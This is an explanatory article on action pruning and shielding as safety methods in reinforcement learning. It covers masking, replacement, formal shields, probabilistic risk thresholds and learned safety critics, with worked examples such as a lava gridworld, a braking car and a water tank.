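# Action pruning as a safety method in reinforcement learning

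## What is action pruning and what is it for?

Action pruning is a safety method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and receiving numerical feedback. A separate component, the pruner, applies a safety test to the actions available in the program's current situation and removes those that fail. The program then chooses from the rest, so it never takes a removed action, even at the start of training. Engineers use the method when a mistake, such as a drone hitting a building or a car hitting a pedestrian, would be too harmful to let the program learn from making it even once.

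### The basics of reinforcement learning

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each time step the agent observes the current state s and chooses an action a. The environment then returns a reward r, a single number, and moves to a new state s′. This move, called a transition, can be random, so T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to s′ after the agent takes action a in state s.

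*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) illustrates action pruning with a gridworld, a small board on which each cell is a state and the actions are one-cell moves up, down, left and right. The goal cell gives a reward of +1, each lava pit cell gives −200, and every other cell gives 0.

The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. A policy can name one action for each state or give each action a probability. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward that arrives t steps from now multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the goal is three moves away, the agent receives its +1 on the third move, when t = 2, and the return is 0.9² = 0.81.

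Two functions keep track of what the agent can expect. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent acts as well as possible from there on. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. With R(s, a) for the immediate reward and A(s) for the set of actions available in s, they fit together like this:

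Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), summed over all next states s′

V(s) = max Q(s, a), over all a in A(s)

If an agent had the correct Q, it would only have to pick the action with the highest value. A learning agent starts with guesses and improves them by acting and comparing the results with its estimates. It therefore has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that do not look best so far. A common method, epsilon-greedy, takes a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

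### Why trial and error is a safety problem

Suppose an agent stands beside a lava pit, and its estimates of how good each action is all start at zero. It rates stepping into the lava the same as stepping away, and lowers its estimate for stepping in only after it has fallen in. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) extended this point to model-free agents in general, which learn from experience without a model of the environment. Without prior knowledge, such an agent avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one.

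Saunders and colleagues called an action catastrophic only if a human overseer would find it unacceptable under any circumstances, even in the first minute of training. A car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, which is merely sub-optimal, but it may not hit a pedestrian. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no way to ensure that catastrophic actions never occur during training. Training in simulation keeps the early mistakes out of the real world, but it requires a good simulator, and Saunders and colleagues doubted that anyone could simulate people accurately enough for many of the tasks that involve them.

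An agent that explores at random can still fall into lava after it has learned to avoid it. Each time an epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 and perfect value estimates stands beside a single lava cell, it steps in with probability 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025. Over 100 such visits, the chance of at least one fall is about 92 percent. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) observed a similar problem in a lava gridworld with slippery tiles, on which the agent slides north or south with probability 0.1. Without a pruner, their agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

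### Pruning in the lava gridworld

In the gridworld of Abel and colleagues, an overseer stands between the agent and the environment. When the agent moves down from cell 34 to cell 33, the overseer lets the move through. The agent then tries to move right from cell 33 into lava. The overseer blocks the action before it reaches the environment, tells the agent that it is still in cell 33, and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent isn't told that anyone intervened, so it observes only that moving right from cell 33 leaves it in place and brings a large penalty. The overseer's program stores the pair (33, right) in a table so that it can block the move by itself next time. The human can stop watching once the table holds every catastrophic pair.

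Written as a formula, pruning changes one thing about the agent's choice. Let D(s, a) be 1 if the pruner judges action a too dangerous in state s, and 0 otherwise. The actions with D(s, a) = 0 form the safe action set, Safe(s). An ordinary agent that follows its estimates chooses

π(s) = argmax Q(s, a), over all a in A(s)

and a pruned agent chooses

π(s) = argmax Q(s, a), over all a in Safe(s)

where argmax means "the action that gives the highest value". Say that the agent in cell 33 wrongly takes the lava for a shortcut and estimates 0.8 for right, 0.7 for down, 0.5 for up and 0.4 for left. Unpruned, it moves right and falls in. Pruned, it moves down. Its mistaken estimate does no harm, because Q plays no part in the test D. The reverse also holds: if D is wrong about the lava, an agent with estimates like these has nothing to protect it.

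If a policy assigns a probability to each action, the pruner sets the probability of each removed action to zero and scales up the rest proportionally so they sum to one. For example, an agent might move right with probability 0.4, down with 0.3, up with 0.2 and left with 0.1. If the pruner removes the move right, the probabilities become 0.5 for down, 0.33 for up and 0.17 for left.

The restriction reaches into the future as well. Abel and colleagues gave the value function of a pruned agent as

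V(s) = max [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ], over all a in Safe(s)

The V on the right-hand side is the value for an agent that can choose only safe actions later. A pruned agent is in effect solving a different problem, with the same states and rewards but fewer actions. It loses nothing if the best action remains available in every state, but it may get less reward if the pruner removes that action in any state.

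### Four ways to intervene

A safety method can block a dangerous action at several points, and researchers do not use consistent names for these points.

The most direct way to prune actions is an action mask, a list the agent receives before it chooses, with a 1 for each action it may take and a 0 for each it may not. In cell 33, if the only lava is on the right, the mask for up, down, left and right is 1, 1, 1, 0. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls this preemptive shielding. A shield there is a pruner or action corrector that engineers compute from a model of the environment and a formal safety requirement. Masking needs a learning algorithm that accepts the mask as an input. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) notes that several popular algorithms have such versions, including proximal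 policy optimization and deep Q-learning. When no action passes the test, the agent needs a fallback, and Pranger and Könighofer's software allows the least risky action.

In the lava gridworld, the overseer rejects the agent's proposed actions until the agent proposes one that passes. Abel and colleagues favoured this method because it requires no access to the agent's internals, but an agent that learns slowly from the penalty may propose the same step into lava many times. Alshiekh and colleagues suggested a quicker variant in which the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield picks the first safe one. If the list ranks every action by Q-value, the shield picks the safe action with the highest Q-value.

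In replacement, when the agent proposes a dangerous action, the safety component sends a different one to the environment, such as braking, and the agent does not choose again. Saunders and colleagues did this in Atari games, first with a human overseer and then with a classifier trained to imitate the human. The substitute may be a fixed action, the output of a backup controller, or a random draw from the safe action set. In cell 33, a component whose fixed substitute is "up" moves the agent up, although the agent would have preferred down. Replacement works with any learning algorithm but reduces performance somewhat. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a component that steps in only at the last moment can also make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region.

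*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) formulates projection as replacing an unsafe action with the safe action closest to it. If the agent proposes a steering angle of 12 degrees and anything beyond 8 is unsafe, the car steers at 8. This suits actions that are quantities, such as angles or forces. It makes little sense for discrete actions such as "up", "down" and "right", because there is no clear way to measure which of them are closer together.

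Masking, rejection, replacement and projection all prevent the dangerous action, but only masking and rejection are pruning in the strict sense, because the agent itself picks the executed action from those that remain. Replacement and projection are better described as action correction, because something other than the agent determines the executed action. The difference disappears when only one safe action exists. Otherwise it can matter a good deal, because learning from actions the agent did not choose is different from learning from its own choices. Studies of shields often cover both kinds, so a result for "shielding" may not apply to pruning.

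### Hard methods, soft methods and sparse danger

Pruning is a hard method, meaning that a removed action has probability zero. A soft method keeps every action available but makes the risky ones less attractive or less likely, for instance through a penalty in the reward or a limit on average harm. Unlikely actions can still happen often over a long training run. Saunders and colleagues ruled out constant human supervision with runs of 100 million time steps in mind. Over that many steps, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per step would lead to about 100 catastrophes. The advantage of a soft method is that the agent can still take a risk when the reward is large enough, whereas pruning rules the action out however large the reward.

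Removing actions completely does not by itself guarantee safety. Krasowski and colleagues sorted safety methods into those with no formal guarantee, those with a guarantee that holds with some probability, and those with a guarantee that always holds. A pruner can belong to any of these groups, depending on the test it uses to decide which actions to remove. It may let a dangerous action through (a missed danger) or remove a harmless one (a false alarm). In their slippery gridworld, Pranger and Könighofer masked every action whose probability of leading into the lava was above a threshold, which they set at 0.01 in one experiment and 0.001 in another. The pruned agents still fell in a small number of times, because the remaining actions carried a little risk.

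How the two families compare may depend on how common danger is. Danger is sparse when only a small share of the states and actions the agent encounters can lead to a catastrophe. On a board of 20 by 20 cells with one lava pit near the middle, for example, only four of the roughly 1,600 combinations of cell and move, or 0.25%, lead into the lava. But the share the agent encounters also depends on where it goes. If the shortest route to the goal runs along the edge of the pit, a well-trained agent will spend much of its time beside the lava, so it will often encounter danger even though few moves on the board are dangerous.

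Catastrophes can be infrequent and still add up. In the Atari game Road Runner, an agent that Saunders and colleagues trained without oversight died on only about one frame in 200, but this amounted to more than ten thousand deaths during training.

### From faster search to safer exploration

Action pruning can also speed up learning, a purpose unrelated to safety. A program learning chess, for example, gains nothing from considering illegal moves, so a mask can remove them. Abel and colleagues tested this use in Taxi, a gridworld in which the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Their pruner blocked the agent from dropping the passenger anywhere else, with a penalty of only −0.01 per attempt. This removed a large share of the states the agent could otherwise reach, and both of the learning algorithms they tried collected substantially more reward. Evidence that pruning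 speeds up learning is not evidence that it makes learning safe, because missing a useless action in Taxi only wastes some of the agent's time, while missing a dangerous action in a safety application lets the catastrophe happen.

Reinforcement learning researchers first used action pruning to speed up learning. Abel and colleagues traced it to efforts to shrink the search for good behaviour, citing work from 1996 onwards. Control theorists had studied supervisors that disable some of a lower-level controller's actions as early as 1987. Safe exploration became a separate research problem in the late 2000s and early 2010s, and in 2017 the groups of Abel, Saunders and Alshiekh all published ways to block dangerous actions while an agent learns.

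In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) observed that real projects often simply hard-code the avoidance of known disasters. For example, a robot helicopter can have a fixed routine that overrides the learned policy and gains altitude whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. Strictly speaking, this is action replacement rather than pruning. They thought hard-coding worked well when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them in advance. They did not expect anyone to be able to list everything that could go wrong for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation. A pruner for such an agent therefore needs a test that can judge actions nobody thought to forbid.

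## How is an action judged dangerous when the environment can be modelled?

In the lava gridworld, a move is dangerous only if the next cell is lava, so a pruner can check it by looking one step ahead. But in many environments a catastrophe becomes unavoidable well before it happens, such as when a vehicle is moving too fast to stop. The pruner then has to look further ahead, which it can do if its designers have a model of which states can follow each action.

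### Why a one-step check fails

Suppose a car is 40 metres from a wall and driving straight at it at 20 m/s. Each second, the agent can brake by 5 m/s, hold the speed, or accelerate by 5 m/s, and the car then travels at the new speed for one second. Braking would leave the car 25 metres from the wall, holding the speed would leave it 20 metres away, and accelerating would leave it 15 metres away. The car does not reach the wall in any of these cases, so a check of the next state alone passes all three actions.

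Say the agent holds its speed. The car is now 20 metres away at 20 m/s. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it covers 15 metres in the next second and 10 in the second after that, and hits the wall. The car was in a dead end as soon as the agent held its speed, although the crash was still two seconds away.

A better test uses the stopping distance. From 20 m/s, the car covers 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 metres under full braking. Let B(v) be the stopping distance from speed v, so that B(25) = 50, B(20) = 30, B(15) = 15 and B(10) = 5. At a distance of d metres from the wall, an action that changes the speed to v′ is safe if the car can still stop afterwards:

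d − v′ > B(v′)

At 40 metres and 20 m/s, braking passes because it leaves 25 metres and stopping then takes 15. Holding speed leaves 20 metres when stopping takes 30, and accelerating leaves 15 when stopping takes 50, so both fail. At 60 metres, holding speed also passes, with 40 metres left and 30 needed to stop, but accelerating still fails, with 35 left and 50 needed.

An agent that starts in a safe state and follows this rule never runs out of safe actions. Braking reduces the distance to the wall and the stopping distance by the same amount, so if the car could stop in time before, it still can. More generally, every action a pruner permits must lead only to states that also have a permitted action. Control engineers call a set of states control invariant if an agent in the set can always choose an action that keeps it there.

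Few environments have a formula as simple as B(v), but if the number of states is finite, a program can find the safe ones by elimination. It first deletes the states in which the catastrophe has happened. It then deletes any state in which every available action could lead to a deleted state, and repeats this step until nothing changes. In the car example, the first pass deletes the state "5 metres, 15 m/s", because the car would cover 10 metres even while braking. The second pass deletes "20 metres, 20 m/s", because braking there leads to the state just deleted. The third deletes "40 metres, 25 m/s" for the same reason. The agent can stay safe indefinitely from any state that remains.

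### Verified actions and the induction

In practice, a pruner can often prove only some of the safe actions to be safe. Krasowski and colleagues describe this with a safety function φ(s, a), which returns 1 if a checking program has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The program computes a set of states that includes everything the action could lead to, and usually some states that it could not. It returns 1 only if every state in this set is safe and has a verified action of its own. The verified actions therefore lie inside the truly safe ones:

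verified actions ⊆ truly safe actions ⊆ all actions

Such a checker can raise false alarms, but it never misses a danger as long as its model is right. Suppose the car's designers know only that braking reduces the speed by between 4 and 5 m/s each second. The checker has to use the lower figure, which gives a stopping distance from 20 m/s of 16 + 12 + 8 + 4 = 40 metres. At 40 metres from the wall it rejects even braking, although a car that slows by 5 m/s each second would stop 10 metres short of the wall.

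Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to compute φ. The designers can compute a control invariant set in advance, so the checker only has to confirm that every state an action could lead to is in that set. Alternatively, the checker can predict what happens if the agent takes the action and then follows a planned sequence, such as full braking. It verifies the action if every predicted state is safe and the sequence ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill.

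The proof that the agent stays safe is by induction. It assumes that the agent starts in a state with at least one verified action. Whichever verified action the agent picks, every possible next state is safe and has a verified action, because φ would otherwise have returned 0. The same argument applies at each step until the episode ends. The final state only has to be safe, since the agent does not act again. The proof holds however the agent chooses among the verified actions, even if it is untrained and chooses at random. The assumption about the starting state is necessary because pruning cannot prevent a crash if, for example, the car starts 20 metres from the wall at 20 m/s.

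In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) explains that the alternative, verifying the finished policy after training, is rarely feasible for autonomous vehicles. Engineers would have to check the policy in every traffic situation that could occur, and again after every update. Checking actions while the vehicle runs involves only its current state.

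### Look-ahead in Pommerman

Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, built a pruner for Pommerman, a game in which four agents on an 11-by-11 board try to blow each other up. At each step an agent can move in one of four directions, stay still, or drop a bomb. The bomb explodes ten steps later and kills any agent within reach of its flames, including the one that dropped it. On a typical starting board, an agent that moves at random after dropping a bomb has about a 40% chance of killing itself. If it has to drop eight bombs to reach its opponents, it has a 0.6⁸, or less than 2%, chance of surviving them all. In the worst case, a long corridor, only one of about two million (5⁹) sequences of moves is safe.

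For each action, the pruner finds the cell the agent would end up in. It then compares n, the number of steps from there to the nearest cell that no bomb can reach, with m, the number of steps until the first bomb that covers the agent's new cell explodes. The pruner keeps the action if m is greater than n.

For example, suppose an agent is four steps from safety in a corridor, and the bomb behind it will have four steps left after the agent's next action. If the agent moves forward, it will be three steps from safety, and the pruner keeps the move because 4 > 3. If the agent stays still, it will still need four steps, so the pruner removes that action. It also removes the move back, which would leave the agent five steps from safety.

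To find n, the program tries every route out of the cell, skipping cells that would be in flames when the agent arrived. It never has to search more than about ten steps ahead, because by then every bomb on the board has exploded. It tests the bomb action in the same way, so the agent cannot drop a bomb where it would have no escape.

Gao and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimization against opponents that never moved. Agents trained with the pruner learned to win, while those trained without it did not win once in 5,000 rounds of 80 games each. The agents trained with the pruner then won about 42% of their games against three copies of the game's standard hand-written player, where an equally strong player would win about 25%. These results show that pruning made the game learnable, but not how many deaths it prevented, because the experiments did not measure suicides.

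This pruner never removes an optimal move if the agent can see the whole board and no bombs or opponents move. In a real game, an opponent can step into the only escape route after the pruner has approved an action. Gao and colleagues suggest also searching every move the opponents could make, but that search would be much larger. When the agent sees only part of the board, the pruner treats the unseen cells as walls. This can lead it to reject safe moves, and it doesn't account for bombs outside the agent's view.

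### Shields as games against the environment

Alshiekh and colleagues treated the environment itself as an opponent. Their shield comes from a program that computes in advance, for every state, whether the environment could force a violation of the safety requirement.

One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and has to learn to save energy. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must not overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in its new position for at least three seconds after each switch to limit wear.

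The designers first write this requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It has operators such as G, for "at every step", and X, for "at the next step". The part about overflowing is simply G(level < 100). The rule that a closed valve stays closed is

G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that.

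A program turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine whose state records what matters about the past, such as how long ago the valve last switched. The designers also supply a simplified model of the environment, called an abstraction, which gives the water levels that can follow each action. The program combines the two into a game, which has 602 states for the water tank. The environment picks the next water level from those the abstraction allows, and the agent picks the valve position. The agent loses if it violates the requirement.

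The program then solves the game with the elimination procedure from the car example. This finds the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. In each state, the shield permits only the actions that are certain to keep the agent in the winning region.

For the water tank, the shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening the valve can let in up to 2 litres per second for three seconds, so the level could rise from 93 litres to 99, or from 94 to 100. The shield also prevents the agent from closing the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can open again. Both limits follow from the model and the three-second rule, so the requirement does not have to state them.

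Alshiekh and colleagues used the same induction as before to prove that the shield always leaves at least one action. They also proved that it interferes as little as possible. It removes an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, taking that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

The abstraction only has to cover what matters for safety, so it can be much simpler than the agent's observations. In the Atari game Seaquest, the agent learned from images of the screen, while the shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board to ensure that the submarine surfaced before its oxygen ran out.

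### Rules about the past

Solving a game can be expensive. For a requirement in temporal logic, the time to build a shield can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, in *Pure-Past Action Masking*, avoid the game by having designers write a rule for each action directly. The rule can refer to the present and the past but not to the future, and the agent may take the action only if the rule is true. For the water tank, the rule for opening the valve is

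level ≤ 93, and if the valve is closed now, it was also closed at the two previous steps

The program can check such a rule without storing the whole history. Whether each part of the rule is true now depends only on the current observation and on which parts were true one step earlier, so the memory needed grows with the length of the rule, not the length of the run.

In one experiment, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It must not serve alcohol to children or give any guest a second drink, but it cannot tell children from adults and does not remember whom it has served. The mask has this information and removes the "serve" action when it would break a rule. A comparison robot that received extra rewards for obeying the rules, instead of a mask, broke them a median of 164.5 times.

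Varricchione and colleagues proved that, given the same information, these masks can express every restriction that a shield can. However, the designer of a mask has to do the looking ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues obtained the number 93 in the rule above by solving the game, whereas here the designer has to work it out and write it in. The method also assumes, without checking, that the rules always leave at least one action. It therefore suits requirements that translate easily into conditions on single actions, such as "do not serve this guest twice", better than those that require planning.

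### Masks when the facts have to be read from an image

A pruner can enforce a rule such as "no second drink" only if it can detect whether a guest has already had one. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) studied cases in which the designers know the rules but nobody has written a program to extract the relevant facts from the agent's observations. In one task, the agent solves Sudoku puzzles from images of handwritten digits. It may write a 3 in a cell only if there is no 3 in the same row or column, so masking illegal moves depends on reading the digits correctly.

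Their system trains a neural network to turn the image into a list of facts, such as "the top left cell contains a 1". A logical circuit built from the puzzle's rules gives zero probability to impossible lists, such as one with two numbers in the same cell. The system takes the most probable list, checks each action's rule against it, and gives zero probability to every action that fails the check. It learns to read the digits without labelled examples, using only feedback on whether a move led to a board that breaks the rules.

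Across 16 puzzle tasks, between 0.1% and 6.1% of training episodes contained a violation, compared with more than 98% in 14 of the 16 tasks under ordinary proximal policy optimization. Violations still occur because the network has to be trained on some before it can recognise them, and Han and colleagues found that most of them came early in training. These early mistakes are harmless in Sudoku, but in other settings any of them could be catastrophic.

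### When some risk is unavoidable

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues remove every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. In a highly random environment, this may leave very few actions, or none. For example, a car on a road has some chance of a collision whatever it does, even if it stays parked.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available in the same state. Let risk(s, a) be the lowest probability of a catastrophe that the agent can achieve if it takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits the action if

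δ × risk(s, a) ≤ the risk of the safest action in s

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. If δ is 1, only the safest actions remain, and if δ is 0, all of them do. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the smallest possible risk.

If three actions have risks of 1%, 1.5% and 5%, a shield with δ = 0.5 permits the first two, because their risks are at most twice the lowest. In a more dangerous state, where the risks are 30%, 50% and 90%, it also permits the first two. A fixed risk threshold of 10% would permit all three actions in the first state and none in the second. The relative rule always permits at least one action, but it can let the agent choose a 50% risk when a 30% one is available. When the safest action carries no risk, the rule blocks every action that carries any risk, however small.

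Jansen and colleagues tested their shield in the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They estimated how the ghosts move by observing them in small mazes, then computed the risk of being caught within the next ten steps. They stopped at ten steps because errors in the model add up over time, and because the probability of being caught over an unlimited period is often 1.

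In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. With two ghosts, the figures were 40% and 4%, and with three, 7% and 1%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent never won with or without the shield, although its average score was much higher with it. Jansen and colleagues explain that a ten-step horizon is too short to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the agent. As in the one-step check of the car, the agent enters a dead end because the catastrophe lies beyond the pruner's horizon.

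Judging risk one action at a time can also let the total risk exceed a limit, because the risk of each action is calculated as if the agent will act as safely as possible afterwards, and the shield doesn't make it do so. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) give an example with three steps. At each of the first two, the agent can take or decline a gamble with a 10% chance of disaster. At the third, a 10% risk is unavoidable. The total risk is 1 − 0.9² = 19% if the agent takes one gamble and 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% if it takes both. Suppose the designers want to keep the total below 20%. A relative shield with δ = 0.5 permits each gamble, because the risk of taking it (19%) is less than twice the risk of declining it (10%), so the agent can take both and exceed the limit. To enforce the limit, the shield would have to remember whether the agent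 took the first gamble.

Heck and colleagues proved that no shield, even one with a memory, can both keep the probability of catastrophe within a limit for every agent and leave alone every agent that already respects the limit. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to room A or room B, each of which has a safe action and a deadly one, and the limit is 50%. An agent that would choose the deadly action in only one of the rooms respects the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both dies for certain. When an agent in room A tries to take the deadly action, the shield has no information about what it would have done in room B. Blocking the action would interfere with an acceptable agent, but permitting it in both rooms would fail to stop the agent that always chooses it. The problem does not arise if the limit is zero, because the shield then blocks both deadly actions.

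### Building shields for larger environments

The number of states in a model grows very quickly with the number of things it includes. A full model of Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man maze has about 10⁵⁰ states, mainly because every dot can be present or eaten. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the agent, so the researchers left them out, which reduced the model to about 10¹² states. They then calculated the risk separately for each position and each ghost, and ignored ghosts too far away to reach the agent within ten steps. With these shortcuts, the calculation for the largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core.

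Heck and colleagues' recent work addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the shield must keep the risk of the whole run below a limit. They start with a strict shield that permits only the safest actions. They then check each choice that an agent has made or tried to make, and permit it if the worst-case risk of the enlarged shield stays within the limit. They can do this from recorded data before the shield goes into use, or between episodes while the agent is running. They also showed that updating the shield during an episode would break the guarantee.

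The table gives their results for a simulated delivery drone whose agent pursued its goal without regard for safety. The limit on the probability of a crash was 20%.

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of the agent's choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Strict: only the safest actions | 0% | 21% |
| Simple risk comparison, one action at a time | 24% | 100% |
| New shield, built while running | 16% | 54% |
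| New shield, built from recorded data | 20% | 66% |

In this case the simple comparison had no effect, while the new shields stayed within the limit and left the agent more than twice as many choices as the strict one. With an agent that acted at random in the same environment, however, the simple comparison kept the crash probability at about 5% and permitted more actions than either of the new shields.

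The largest model in these experiments had about 87,000 states. On that model, the shield that updates while running handled about 900 decisions per second, compared with about 2,200 for the strict shield. Even the slower rate is fast enough for many uses, but the model is far smaller than the Pac-Man model, which had 10¹² states. Jansen and colleagues could handle that many states because they calculated the risk in small pieces over ten steps and gave up any guarantee about the whole run.

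### What happens when no action passes

At least one action always passes the safety test if the test is based on a control invariant set, the agent starts inside that set, and the model is correct. If any of these conditions fails, the set of safe actions can be empty, and the system then needs a fallback action. The program that Gao and colleagues wrote for Pommerman returns an empty list in this case, so its user must decide what the agent does next.

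One solution is to relax the test. The relative rule of Jansen and colleagues does this automatically, since the safest action always passes. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) combines a fixed threshold with a relative one. Its shield normally permits every action whose risk over a set number of steps is at most θ. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose risk is within a margin κ of the safest action's. With θ = 5% and κ = 2%, for example, an agent whose options have risks of 8%, 9% and 15% may choose between the first two.

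Rules of this kind fail when every available action leads to catastrophe. If the car is 20 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, it will crash whether it brakes, holds its speed or accelerates. Both rules permit all three actions because they are equally likely to cause a crash. But the car would hit the wall at 10 m/s if it braked and at 20 m/s if it held its speed. The rules depend only on the probability of a crash, not its severity, so the designers have to specify separately that the car should brake.

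The other solution is to hand control to a failsafe controller, a simple program that the designers trust, such as one that stops the car. Krasowski and colleagues note that this may be the only option when there is too little time to compute the full set of safe actions. The controller can also be part of the safety test, with the checker verifying an action only if the controller could safely take over afterwards, so that a fallback is always available. But if the agent is already in a dead end, the controller can only limit the damage.

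### What the guarantee rests on

All of these proofs assume that the pruner observes the state correctly. Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s, 48 metres from the wall, but its sensor reads 52. Holding the speed requires more than 50 metres, so the pruner permits it. The car is then 28 metres from the wall and needs 30 to stop. If the designers know that the sensor is never off by more than 5 metres, they can restore the guarantee by subtracting 5 from every reading, but this doesn't work if the error has no known limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) proposes shields that work with the probabilities of noisy sensor readings instead of classing each action as safe or unsafe. These shields make better use of uncertain information and make the policy safer, but they don't guarantee safety.

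The safety requirement also has to be complete, because a shield enforces only what its designers wrote down. The Seaquest shield made the submarine surface in time for oxygen, but its requirement did not cover enemy submarines. Krasowski points out that people understand "never collide" at once, but a formal version is tedious to write, and a vehicle has to obey many traffic rules as well. A requirement can also be too strict. If a car must never be where another driver could hit it, the checker may verify only standing still as safe, even at a junction. Designers often limit the requirement, and therefore the guarantee, to collisions that the car itself would cause.

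Finally, the model may be simpler than the real environment and may allow things that never happen, but it must include everything the real environment can do. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, for example, uses an abstraction in which water flows into a tank at no more than 2 litres per second. If water flows in at 3 litres per second, the game counts as won for the agent from then on, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. Every action then passes the test, so the shield no longer protects the tank.

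Brorholt and colleagues do not require a complete model. Designers supply only the list of states that can follow each action, and the program estimates the probabilities while the agent learns. Because the estimates are uncertain, the program calculates a range for the risk of each action. If the range is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the upper end and removes the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and permits it. As the agent gathers data, the ranges narrow and the two shields come to agree. Until then, the robust shield may remove so many actions that the agent never gathers the data it needs, while the optimistic shield lets the agent gather that data but may permit actions whose risk is above the limit.

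## How is an action judged dangerous when the risk must be learned?

The methods so far need at least a list of the states that can follow each action. Nobody can write such a list for a robot arm that handles loose objects, but it is usually easy to tell when something has gone wrong, such as when a stack of blocks has fallen over. A program can then learn a safety critic from experience, which is a function that takes a state and an action and estimates the risk. The pruner removes the actions whose estimated risk is above a threshold.

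### The recursion behind a safety critic

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) trains a safety critic from a single signal, c(s), which is 1 if state s is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. An episode ends at a catastrophe, so its signals add up to 1 if a catastrophe happens and 0 if not. The expected sum is therefore the probability of a catastrophe, which a program can learn the same way it learns an expected return.

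If the catastrophe has already happened, the risk is 1. If it has not, the risk of an action is the average risk of what follows:

risk(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) × γ_risk × E[risk(s′, a′)]

E is the average over the possible next states s′ and the actions a′ the agent may take there. The discount factor γ_risk works like the one for rewards. If γ_risk is 1, the result is the exact probability of a catastrophe.

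Suppose a robot arm has to pull a block out of a stack. The stack can be steady, wobbling or toppled, and toppling is the catastrophe. When the stack is steady, a fast pull makes it wobble half the time and a slow pull makes it wobble 10% of the time. When it is wobbling, the stack topples 80% of the time if the arm keeps pulling and 10% of the time if the arm holds still. In all other cases the episode ends safely.

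With γ_risk = 1, the calculation starts from the end of the chain. The toppled state has a risk of 1, so in the wobbling state pulling on has a risk of 0.8 and holding still a risk of 0.1. If the robot chooses between these two at random, the average risk in the wobbling state is 0.45. One step further back, this gives

risk(steady, fast pull) = 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225

risk(steady, slow pull) = 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045

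A pruner with a risk threshold of 15% removes the fast pull from the steady state and pulling on from the wobbling state.

In practice, a critic must learn these probabilities. It starts with arbitrary estimates, and after each step the program moves the estimate for the last action towards the right-hand side of the equation. Suppose the estimates for all four actions start at 0 and each update closes half the gap. The robot pulls fast, the stack wobbles, the robot pulls on, and the stack topples. The estimate for pulling on rises to 0.5, but the estimate for the fast pull stays at 0, because pulling on still had an estimate of 0 when the program updated it. If the same thing happens again, the estimate for the fast pull rises to 0.25. Each update carries the risk back by only one action, so the pruner permits the fast pull until the risk is reflected in its estimate.

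Designers often set γ_risk below 1, which gives later catastrophes less weight in the risk estimate. *Bresa* (2025), a method for robots that touch and push objects, uses a separate discount factor for risk on the grounds that risk depends on shorter-term effects than the task does. But discounting makes a distant catastrophe look like a small risk. If γ_risk is 0.9, a catastrophe that is certain to happen in 20 steps has a value of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so an action that leads to it would be allowed under a 15% risk threshold. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) avoids the problem by giving every catastrophe the same cost, however late it comes.

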